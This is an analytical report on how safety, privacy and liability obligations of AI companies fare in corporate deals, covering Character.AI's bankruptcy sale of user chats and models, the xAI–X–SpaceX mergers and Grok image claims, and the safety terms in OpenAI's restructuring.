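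The backer matters to future users as well as to rival bidders. A new company owns only what its investors put into it, so if the chatbot injures someone next year, how much that person can collect may depend on how much money Octave's fund has kept in Smirks and Pangs.

The auction on 1 December raised the cash price from $10 million to $24.7 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) values the whole bid at over $32 million, including "other valuable consideration", which it does not itemize. Immersive Holdings will get the app if Smirks and Pangs does not complete the purchase.

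| | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash, over $32 million in all |
| Models and other technology | A non-exclusive licence to some of the technology | Ownership of the models |
| App, website and brand | No | Yes |
| Accounts and chat histories | No | Yes, except those of under-18 users |
| Other assets | Certain rights to sue | 58 contracts for servers and AI infrastructure |

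The two deals would bring in $44.7 million in cash, less than the company owes. The company is still losing money, and at the reported rate it would lose $21 million to $24 million between the filing and the planned closing on about 31 December, nearly as much as Smirks and Pangs would pay in cash. Injured users are unsecured creditors and are unlikely to be paid in full.

The rights to sue that Disney is buying could also affect creditors, who sometimes get money when a bankrupt company sues people it paid before it failed. If Disney's purchase includes any right to recover the 2024 payments to investors, Disney could choose not to sue. The company's announcement does not specify which claims are included.

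### What the contract gives the buyer

Smirks and Pangs signed a 60-page contract on 16 November. Objections to its role as stalking horse were due two days later. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) compared the contract with the template and found several additions about users. Character.AI now made representations (formal statements of fact) about users' consent, age checks, minors and its dealings with state attorneys general.

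These representations expire when the sale closes. A buyer that discovers a false representation can usually refuse to complete the purchase, or complete it and sue the seller afterwards. Smirks and Pangs could only refuse to complete it. Suing later would achieve little anyway, because a bankrupt seller will soon have paid its money out to creditors. Users gain little from the representations even before they expire, because the company made them to the buyer. If Character.AI misdescribed its age checks, the buyer could refuse to complete the purchase, but a parent could not use the contract to make anyone fix the checks.

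The buyer makes no promises in the contract about privacy or safety after the closing. Any such duties would have to come from the sale order or from ordinary law, and the contract sets conditions for the order too:

- It must approve the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".
- It must find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before the closing.
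- It must not impose obligations on the buyer that the buyer has not accepted.

The last condition matters most for safety. Shannon could still add a duty to the order, such as keeping children out of open-ended chats, but the buyer could then presumably withdraw. In practice, the states have to persuade Smirks and Pangs as well as the judge. They faced a similar task in the General Motors and 23andMe sales.

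Their leverage depends on what would happen if the sale failed. In the TWA case, the threat to thousands of jobs gave the court a strong reason to accept the buyer's terms. That argument is weaker here. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew and the backup bidder did too, the app might close. Creditors would lose the sale price and users would lose characters that many of them care about, but the app could no longer harm anyone. Kentucky is already asking a court to bar the company from deploying its chatbots, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Families with claims against the company may want the app closed but would collect less if it were.

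### What the states asked for

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia notified the court of the issues a sale would have to address. Their notice covered child safety, age checks, chatbots posing as doctors and the handling of users' chats, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). It set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its data, none of which were in the company's template contract. The states also wanted any buyer to honor users' earlier opt-outs from uses of their data, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*.

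On 20 November a coalition that had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia filed a formal objection to the sale to Smirks and Pangs. It had separately objected to Disney's licence. More than 21 million US accounts were involved, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), said some users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with characters presented as a "therapist" or a "physician".

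| Request in the November objection | Position before the hearing |
|---|---|
| Reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder, and refuse it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won | Shannon accepted the bidder once the company agreed to name its backer, and it won the auction |
| Leave out children's conversations and other sensitive information | The company says no under-18 accounts will transfer, but adults' chats will |
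| Leave out models trained on the sensitive data | Undecided |
| Don't transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and chatbot laws require | Undecided |

One of the states' complaints is probably too strong. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), a press release from Oregon's justice department, says that whoever buys the data "would have no obligation" to honor users' deletion requests. The contract creates no such obligation, but Oregon, California and many other states have general privacy laws that let consumers have their data deleted, and a company holding millions of accounts would normally be large enough for those laws to apply. The buyer would owe that duty because it holds the data, whatever its contract with Character.AI says.

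### Which children the company's answer leaves out

The company replied that this "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that Smirks and Pangs will run the platform, and that accounts are moving so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. Under-18 users' accounts and associated data will not transfer.

This is a real concession and apparently a recent one, since the attorneys general were still objecting to the sale of minors' chats a week before the auction. But it probably does not cover every child's chats. The company knows users' ages mainly from what they entered, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that children could get around its restrictions with a false birthdate. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would have an adult account, which would go to the buyer unless the company had identified the user as a child in some other way.

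On its ordinary meaning, the company's exclusion for accounts of under-18 users would not cover users who have since turned 18. Suppose someone opened an account at 16, confided in a therapist character for a year, and is now 18. The exclusion would let the whole chat history transfer, even though the states' objection to the sale of chats "created when they were minors" would cover these conversations.

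The minors' data that the buyer does not receive stays with the bankruptcy estate, the company's remaining property, which goes to pay its creditors. Deleting the chats promptly would protect the children's privacy but destroy the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote to a child who was later hurt. If the chats are kept, a company with few staff left must guard some of its most sensitive conversations. A sensible court order would probably preserve the chats of people with claims, under restricted access, and set a date for deleting the rest.

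The announcement also describes the buyer as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld". If Smirks and Pangs repeats this to users and then fails to keep to it, the FTC or a state could call that deceptive. FTC staff gave Facebook a similar warning when it bought WhatsApp. But the statement appeared on Character.AI's own blog, and a promise of "high" standards is too vague for regulators to show that any particular change breaks it. A commitment to keep under-18s out of open-ended chats would be much easier to enforce.

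### The privacy ombudsman

The company at first argued that it did not need a consumer privacy ombudsman because its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data. The US Trustee disagreed on 27 October and called the policy "ambiguous", according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The attorneys general pointed to the policy's statement that the company did not sell personal information.

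The US Trustee also quoted the chatbot, which told a user who asked whether conversations were private that it would not share them "without your explicit permission". Jones recounts that a therapist character gave testers from two consumer groups a similar assurance and added "That's a promise". If Shannon follows the 23andMe ruling, these replies won't affect whether the Code requires an ombudsman, because only the formal privacy policy counts for that purpose. They might still matter under deception law, because a user who asks a company's product about privacy and gets a clear answer has more reason to rely on that answer than on a policy they never opened.

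On 30 October Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on 18 November, less than three weeks before the hearing. News reports up to 6 December mention no findings from Thomson.

The Code requires a review only of personal data, but this review may cover more. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the court ordered the ombudsman to review any sale involving users' data or "AI-related assets and platform operations". If that is right, Thomson could advise on models trained on users' chats, and perhaps on how the buyer will run the service. The advice would still concern privacy, and Shannon would not have to follow it.

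### Whether to sell models trained on children's chats

Leaving children's chats out of the sale does not remove what the models learned from them. Character.AI discloses that it trains its models on users' interactions, and that this data may include personal information. Kentucky alleges that the company used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model and failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13. Jones writes that models can retain personal information from their training data, and that people can sometimes extract that information.

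The states therefore asked Shannon to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, and cited two cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models:

- **Everalbum** ran a photo app. The FTC's order required it to destroy models and algorithms it had built using biometric information collected through the app.
- **WW International**, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss program for children. A 2022 order required both companies to destroy certain data about children, and every model or algorithm they had built from personal details that the program gathered from under-13s.

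The reasoning behind model deletion is that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. If it had to delete only the data, it could collect data unlawfully, train a model on it, and then give up data it no longer needed. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America also raised model deletion in a letter to Shannon. European data protection authorities have listed it as a possible remedy.

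These precedents only partly support the states' request. Both companies agreed to their orders in settlements, so no court had to decide whether to impose the remedy over a company's objection. The FTC had also investigated both companies and brought complaints, whereas Kentucky's allegations about Character.AI are unproven. A judge who has to decide on a sale within weeks would struggle to determine whether Character.AI collected millions of conversations lawfully.

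The loss would also fall on different people. Everalbum and WW bore the loss of their own models. If Shannon excluded Character.AI's models, the buyer would pay less or withdraw, and the loss would fall on the creditors, including families whose children the chatbot allegedly harmed. A good answer to this objection follows from Judge Posner's criticism of free-and-clear sales. If a healthy company would have to destroy a model, bankruptcy should not let creditors sell it.

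If Character.AI's records are good, the court may be able to exclude from the sale only the models that used children's data. According to the states' filings, the company told the buyer that it kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The cost to the buyer of losing those models would depend on how the company built them. If it adapted open models, as it planned to in 2024, the buyer could adapt the originals again using lawfully collected data. Losing a model that the company had trained from scratch would be much more expensive.

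An exclusion might not cover every copy. Google licensed Character.AI's models in 2024, and Disney's licence might cover some of the current models. Shannon can attach conditions to Disney's licence because it is part of this sale, but any copies Google already has are not. The FTC or a state would have to pursue Google separately and show that it had done something wrong.

The states could also wait and act against the buyer after the sale. The contract would protect Smirks and Pangs from liability for past user interactions, but courts have held that a sale order does not shield a buyer from liability for its own conduct after the sale. A regulator could argue that running a model built from unlawfully collected data is new conduct by the buyer. The buyer would reply that any violation occurred when Character.AI collected the data. No court appears to have settled this question, so the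 states have good reason to raise it before the sale closes.

### Which obligations would pass to the buyer

If Shannon approves the sale on the contract's terms, Character.AI's obligations would probably divide like this:

| Obligation | Who would have it |
|---|---|
| Compensation for injuries from chats before the closing | The estate |
| Compensation for injuries from the buyer's chats after the closing | Smirks and Pangs |
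| Penalties in Kentucky's lawsuit | The estate, and the founders for their own conduct |
| The injunction Kentucky wants | Depends on the order |
| Privacy promises about existing chats | Depends on the order |
| The ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | Nobody, unless the buyer adopts it or a law requires it |
| Duties under chatbot laws | Smirks and Pangs, as the operator |

A family whose child was hurt before the sale can claim a share of what is left in the estate. It can also sue others, such as Google or the founders, for their own part in the harm, because an order protecting the buyer does not protect them. If families who have not yet sued received proper notice, the order would bar them from suing the buyer.

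Notifying claimants is harder for Character.AI than it was for General Motors. The company can reach its account holders electronically, but in many of these cases the account holder was a child and the claimant is a parent. The parent may never see a message sent to the child's account, especially if the child has died. The company posted the court's notice on its blog on 5 November, with a deadline of 18 November for most objections to the sale. Under the General Motors ruling, a blog post alone would probably not be enough for a parent who had already complained to the company, because the company knew whom to contact.

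A notice inside the app would also not reach people who have stopped using it. The US Trustee's filing put active users at 12 million a month worldwide, while the states counted more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, so at least nine million of those accounts must be inactive in a typical month.

**Conversations that continue after the sale.** The contract separates interactions before the closing from those after it, but users will not notice a break. Suppose a user starts talking to a character about self-harm in November, continues in January under the new owner, and is hurt in February. The buyer would not be liable for the November replies. The buyer would have produced the January replies itself, using a chat history it chose to acquire, and the sale order could not protect it from a claim about them. The user would still have to prove that the January replies contributed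 to the injury.

The transferred data could help with that proof. If the company's risk scores move with the accounts, Smirks and Pangs will know from its first day which users Character.AI had flagged and will be able to contact them. It could hardly argue later that it had no way of knowing they were at risk. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, much the same facts create a duty to warn under section 13 of the Restatement. The states understandably object to transferring the scores on privacy grounds, but a buyer without them would know less about whom to protect. Shannon could allow the scores to transfer for safety purposes only and forbid the buyer to sell them or use them for advertising.

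**Kentucky's lawsuit.** Kentucky can seek its penalties from the founders and from the estate, where it will compete with other creditors. An injunction against the estate would achieve little, because the estate will no longer run the app. Kentucky asked for an injunction that also binds successors, but if the sale order declares that Smirks and Pangs is not a successor, the state may have to bring a new case against the company. The order could not prevent a case about how the buyer runs the chatbot, but Kentucky would lose time and need evidence from after the closing.

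When Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors in 2025, it called the changes "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its competitors, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The contract does not require the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to continue the ban. The buyer would start with no accounts registered to minors, but minors could sign up the next day. It would have a commercial reason to let them in, since the business was losing over $8 million a month and had given up part of its audience. A sale could undo this ban more easily than any of the company's other safety measures, but the states could prevent this with one sentence in the order if the buyer agreed.

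**Chatbot laws.** The sale affects duties under these laws the least, because they apply to whoever operates a chatbot. California's law on companion chatbots, for example, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who makes one available to people in the state. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with conversations about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. Smirks and Pangs would owe these duties even if its contract and the sale order did not mention them.

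Several more states' chatbot safety laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026), and the attorneys general argue that the sale could violate them. The company expects to close on about 31 December, so the new owner might have one day to prepare. The sale itself may not be unlawful, since laws of this kind usually regulate how a company runs a chatbot, not who owns it. Judge Walsh drew a similar distinction when he allowed the sale of 23andMe. But the states have a practical reason to want the safeguards written into the order, because if the buyer ignored them, the states could go back to Shannon instead of each suing a company that is only a few weeks old.

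## xAI: mergers with X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired the social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026. None of the companies went bankrupt, and the mergers did not cancel any safety obligation. But people with claims against xAI normally can't collect from SpaceX, and X has cited its change of owner as a reason to end a federal privacy order.

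### Direct and triangular mergers

After a direct merger, the combined company owes what each company owed, so the target's creditors can collect from property the buyer owned before the deal.

In a triangular merger, the target merges with a subsidiary of the buyer rather than with the buyer itself. In the reverse form, which Roche used to buy BioVeris, the target survives. In the forward form, the subsidiary survives and takes on the target's debts. Either way, the target's creditors can ordinarily collect only from the surviving company.

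Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets owes $5 billion to people its models have harmed, and a company with $50 billion in assets and few debts acquires it. The injured people could collect in full after a direct merger, but after a triangular merger they could count on only $2 billion unless the new owner chose to put in more.

SpaceX used both triangular forms in turn. Under SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into xAI's top company, X.AI Holdings Corp., and X.AI Holdings Corp. survived. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. The parties intended the two steps to count as one reorganization under US tax law. The LLC inherited the old holding company's debts, and SpaceX itself did not merge with any of these companies.

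The lawyer Gary Simon, quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Gary Simon Discusses with Reuters Triangular Merger of SpaceX and xAI* (2026), explained that under this structure a target's earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. A Reuters report, carried in The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), made a slightly too strong claim, that the structure protects SpaceX from any legal liability from xAI.

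xAI's formal statements in the merger agreement covered only its organization, its shares and its authority to make the deal. Character.AI's buyer had asked for statements about age checks and minors. SpaceX had less need to ask, because Musk was chief executive of both companies.

### Which company owes what

The acquisition of X took effect on 28 March 2025 and the acquisition of xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The main companies are now these:

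| Company | Role | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Parent company, listed on the stock market since June 2026 | Its own debts, and any liability for its own part in running Grok |
| X.AI Holdings LLC | Holding company that survived the 2026 merger | Whatever the old holding company owed |
| X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary X.AI LLC | Develop and run the chatbot Grok | Claims over Grok, and a developer's statutory duties |
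| X Corp. | Runs the social network | The FTC's 2022 order, and claims over its own part in spreading Grok's images |

The evidence on which companies hold Grok comes partly from a complaint by the City of Baltimore (2026), which alleges that X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC own and control it. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reports that X.AI LLC also presented itself as Grok's developer when it sued Colorado over the state's AI law in April, two months after the merger.

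xAI has since changed its name, which does not change its obligations. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk announced another change in October, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence".

xAI's holding company had billions of dollars of debt at the time of the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Lenders can protect themselves by insisting that a parent guarantee its subsidiary's loans. Someone whose photo Grok has altered never gets the chance to bargain for a guarantee.

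SpaceX is rich enough to pay. Its stock market listing raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). In August it reported setting aside $354 million for probable litigation losses, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A parent's accounts include its subsidiaries' expected losses, whichever company legally owes them, so this does not mean that SpaceX has accepted xAI's liabilities as its own.

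### Claims over Grok's sexualized images

In late 2025 X let its users edit photos with Grok, and many used it to digitally undress people without their consent. Baltimore's complaint cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. SpaceX acquired xAI less than four weeks later.

At first, officials and victims dealt only with xAI. Attorneys general from 35 states and territories wrote to it demanding, among other things, that it remove the images and let X users stop Grok from editing their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*. Ten days before the merger with SpaceX, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. In March,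 three more plaintiffs, two of them minors, filed another *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the same two companies, although SpaceX owned both by then.

In March, Baltimore sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, as well as X Corp. and the two xAI companies. Oregon and Virginia did the same in November, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Penalties could reach $2,500 per willful violation in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon.

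SpaceX has a good defense to claims about December and January because it did not own xAI then. Where Baltimore's complaint introduces the defendants, it connects SpaceX to Grok only through the acquisition and Musk's role. The complaint also gives specific reasons why Maryland courts have jurisdiction over xAI and X Corp., but none specific to SpaceX.

The governments could focus on later conduct instead. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported in April that xAI's restrictions seemed to have slowed the flow of abusive images but not stopped it. But owning xAI would not by itself make SpaceX liable. In a 1998 pollution case, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable for its own part in running a subsidiary's facility. It also said courts should presume that people with posts at both companies are acting for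 the subsidiary when they run its business.

This is a problem for Virginia, which alleges that Musk led a decision to promote Grok with sexual content, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Musk could have made that decision as head of xAI rather than of SpaceX. Virginia would have a stronger case against SpaceX if it could show that SpaceX's own staff set Grok's safeguards or advertised them.

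**Looking through the subsidiary.** A claimant could also ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and make SpaceX pay xAI's debts. The xAI companies are organized in Nevada, so Nevada law would probably govern. The claimant would have to prove three things:

- SpaceX influences and governs the subsidiary
- the two are so closely united that they are really inseparable
- treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice

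SpaceX clearly controls xAI, but the other two conditions are harder to prove. Evidence could include bank accounts that mix the two companies' money, or a decision to leave xAI with too little money to pay claims that SpaceX could foresee. An unpaid judgment is usually not enough. If SpaceX moved Grok's weights to another subsidiary for less than they were worth, xAI's creditors could also challenge the move as a fraudulent transfer.

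Courts outside the United States may give these distinctions less weight. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the accounts of Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, because X had not paid its fines, and then collected part of the fines from Starlink. SpaceX did not own X then, but the judge treated Musk's companies as one economic group. SpaceX has warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into Grok's images. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether such a ban would affect all of SpaceX or only xAI.

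The company has not cited its change of owner as a defense in its public statements on the state lawsuits. It said that users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards, which it had "acted promptly to tighten" (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

Including SpaceX in these lawsuits could matter more for injunctions than for money. If a court ordered only the two xAI companies to keep certain safeguards, SpaceX might later move Grok to a different subsidiary, and the states would have to argue that the new subsidiary was a successor. An order against SpaceX itself would avoid most of that dispute.

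### The FTC's order against Twitter

Twitter, as X was then called, agreed to a twenty-year FTC order in 2011 after hackers got into its systems. It later used phone numbers and email addresses users had provided for account security to target ads. In May 2022 it paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a stricter order, which lasts until 2042, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. The order requires a privacy and security program, regular outside assessments, and answers to the FTC's written questions within 14 days.

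Musk bought Twitter that October, and in March 2023 Twitter merged into X Corp. The order binds Twitter and its "successors and assigns", which covers X Corp. Because this was a direct merger, X Corp. would have taken on the duty even without those words. X Corp. does not dispute that it is bound. It reported in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) that it had answered more than 200 FTC demand letters since Musk's takeover.

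xAI and SpaceX own X Corp. but did not succeed to its business, so the order's wording does not bind them merely as owners. Grok trains on US users' posts by default, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026). The order governs X Corp.'s decisions about sharing users' data with xAI, but it does not require xAI to maintain its own privacy program.

X Corp. petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026 to cancel the order or end it by the end of the year. It argued first that the FTC had imposed the order on "a company that no longer exists", pointing to its new owner, its new management and the departure of everyone responsible for the violations. It also argued that the order had cost it nearly $17 million, threatened free speech and, because X belongs to the same family of companies as xAI, held back American AI.

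The FTC can reopen an order if the facts or the law have changed enough, or if the public interest requires it. New management is relevant to whether X still needs supervision, and X can cite an outside assessor who found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. But a new owner can't be enough by itself to justify reopening the order. The order named successors so that it would survive a change of owner. If it didn't, any company could escape an order by selling itself. Budington (2026) made a similar objection in *EFF and Allies*.

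X cites the replacement of Twitter's staff as a reason to end the order, but the departures also weaken its argument. Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog, quotes the FTC's 2024 finding that Musk had directed employees to do things that would have violated the order. Longtime security staff stepped in and added safeguards, which helped the company comply with the order after the takeover.

Twelve states led by Iowa supported the petition, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). It was still pending in late July, when three senators urged the FTC to reject it, as reported in MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026).

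### Rite Aid: the same wording after a break-up

The words "successors and assigns" are less effective when a company sells its business in pieces. In December 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled FTC charges that its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms it had built from them. Rite Aid had been in bankruptcy since October, so the settlement needed the bankruptcy court's approval.

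The order covered Rite Aid's successors and assigns, and the chain was still bound by it after leaving bankruptcy with new owners in September 2024. Rite Aid filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and broke up its business. CVS took over about 60 stores in the Northwest and the prescription files of more than 600 pharmacies, and other chains bought more files. The last Rite Aid stores closed that October, with more than three years of the ban left.

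CVS is probably not bound by the ban. In a 1945 labor case, the US Supreme Court explained that adding "successors and assigns" to an order does not automatically bind everyone who acquires part of the business. Whether a buyer is bound depends on its relationship with the seller, such as whether the sale was a way to evade the order. A rival chain that buys some stores and runs them under its own name looks more like an ordinary purchaser.

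The duty to delete was less vulnerable to a break-up, because no buyer can acquire photos and algorithms that the seller has already destroyed. If a regulator wants an AI company to destroy a model, it should set a deadline that falls before any likely sale.

### xAI's safety framework

xAI was not publicly identified as a signatory of the White House pledges, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, but it did sign the Seoul commitments in 2024. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and let its own May deadline for a final version pass without a public explanation. The final version appeared in August, between the two mergers. In July xAI had also signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with EU law. It declined to sign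 the other chapters.

These remain xAI's promises, and SpaceX did not become a party to them by buying the company. SpaceX's prospectus likewise treats the EU's AI Act and California's and New York's advanced AI laws as risks for its xAI subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

The merger may still have affected who carries out the promises. Bloomberg Government reported that the shareholder group SOC Investment Group had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission because SpaceX's prospectus did not mention an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the deal. SpaceX also now controls the budget for testing Grok.

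If SpaceX wanted a weaker framework, xAI could revise it and publish its reasons, as any Seoul signatory could. Unlike X Corp., it would not have to petition anyone. The Seoul commitment itself would not limit what xAI could remove, though a California statute or the EU's rules might.

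## OpenAI: safety commitments written into a corporate restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its for-profit business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California set 20 conditions for not objecting. Some of these turned safety promises, which are normally hard to enforce, into duties that a state can enforce in court. But the conditions on OpenAI would not bind a company that bought its models.

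### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its purpose, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity" rather than to advance "the private gain of any person". In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity for causes such as health care and education, with no more power over the business than any minority shareholder.

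A nonprofit holds its property for a stated purpose, so its board can't abandon that purpose as easily as an ordinary company can drop a safety pledge. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. One aim of the negotiations was to make sure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

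Either attorney general could have gone to court over the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to bargain. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It still rejected a petition asking California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets; its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". Under the final deal, the nonprofit received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, and special Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint the company's directors.

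### What the safety terms say

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains three terms that matter most here:

- **The mission-only duty.** On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must "consider only the Mission (and may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- **The power to halt a release.** The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board.
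- **Notice to the state.** The nonprofit must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to "a change of control" of OpenAI Group, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

Delaware obtained similar commitments. The terms appear in different documents, which affects who can enforce or change them.

| Term | Where it appears | Who can enforce it | What it takes to change it |
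|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-only duty | OpenAI Group's corporate charter, as the states required | Shareholders; the nonprofit, by removing directors; the states, mainly through the nonprofit | A charter amendment, with the nonprofit's written approval |
| Power to halt a release | A contract between the nonprofit and OpenAI Group, and the agreements with the states | The nonprofit and the states | The two companies can amend their contract, but the nonprofit must tell California before any material change to the committee's authority |
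| Notice to the state | The agreements with the states | The states | In California, both parties' written consent to end the agreement |

Most shareholders have little reason to enforce a duty that requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests. The states are more likely to act. California can take disputes to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement on its own. However, only the nonprofit signed it. If OpenAI Group broke one of the terms, California's simplest case would be against the nonprofit for allowing the breach.

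The mission-only duty also limits directors' reasons but not their decisions. A director who sincerely believes that humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first could vote to release a risky model and still comply. The mission's wording does not settle whether such a release serves the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed all references to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing, but the purpose in its articles did not change.

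One well-known promise stayed largely voluntary. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, the company said it would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The states required OpenAI Group to adopt and publish these principles. But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that would bind it.

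### Whether the terms would bind a buyer

| Term | Buyer of the company | Buyer of the weights alone | Buyer in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-only duty | Yes, while the company and its charter survive | No | No, if it buys only assets |
| Power to halt a release | Yes, unless the nonprofit gives it up | No | No, if it buys only assets |
| Notice to the state | Required before a change of control | Not required for an asset sale as such | The California agreement does not mention bankruptcy |

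Buying every OpenAI Group share that the nonprofit doesn't own would not be enough for a rival to abolish the safety committee, because the nonprofit would still appoint the directors. Holders of two-thirds of the shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, but the nonprofit chooses the replacements.

The rival would therefore need the nonprofit's cooperation. The nonprofit could approve a merger that replaced OpenAI Group's charter, or it could give up its Class N shares, a decision the agreement leaves to its board. Either step would probably count as consenting to a change of control, so California would get its 21 days' notice. The attorney general could hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to examine the deal, but the agreement does not give the office a veto. To stop the sale, the state would have to persuade a court that the nonprofit's directors were breaching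 their duty to the mission.

Those directors would be in an awkward position, because a high price for the nonprofit's stake, worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, would pay for a great deal of charity. Most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so largely the same people would negotiate the sale and then decide whether the nonprofit should allow it.

**Buying only the weights.** OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval for "any sale of material assets", with materiality judged against the company and its subsidiaries as a whole. The weights of its best model would surely be material, but those of an old model might not be. The list of events that require 21 days' notice to California does not mention asset sales, so the state might first learn of one at its regular meetings with the company.

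The California agreement would not require a buyer of OpenAI's model weights to keep the safety committee or the duty to consider only the mission. It has no clause covering "successors and assigns", as the FTC's order against Twitter did, and uses the word "successor" only for a committee that might replace the safety committee. The nonprofit could fill this gap by approving a sale only if the buyer agreed to equivalent terms.

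A licence like Google's with Character.AI might not need the nonprofit's approval, because it is not obviously a sale. Microsoft already has rights to OpenAI's technology, and those rights have included AGI since the restructuring. The safety committee oversees only OpenAI and the companies it controls, so it has no say over what Microsoft does with the models. The committee might be able to block a new licence on security grounds, because it has the right to approve actions "relating to safety and security". But OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets those words.

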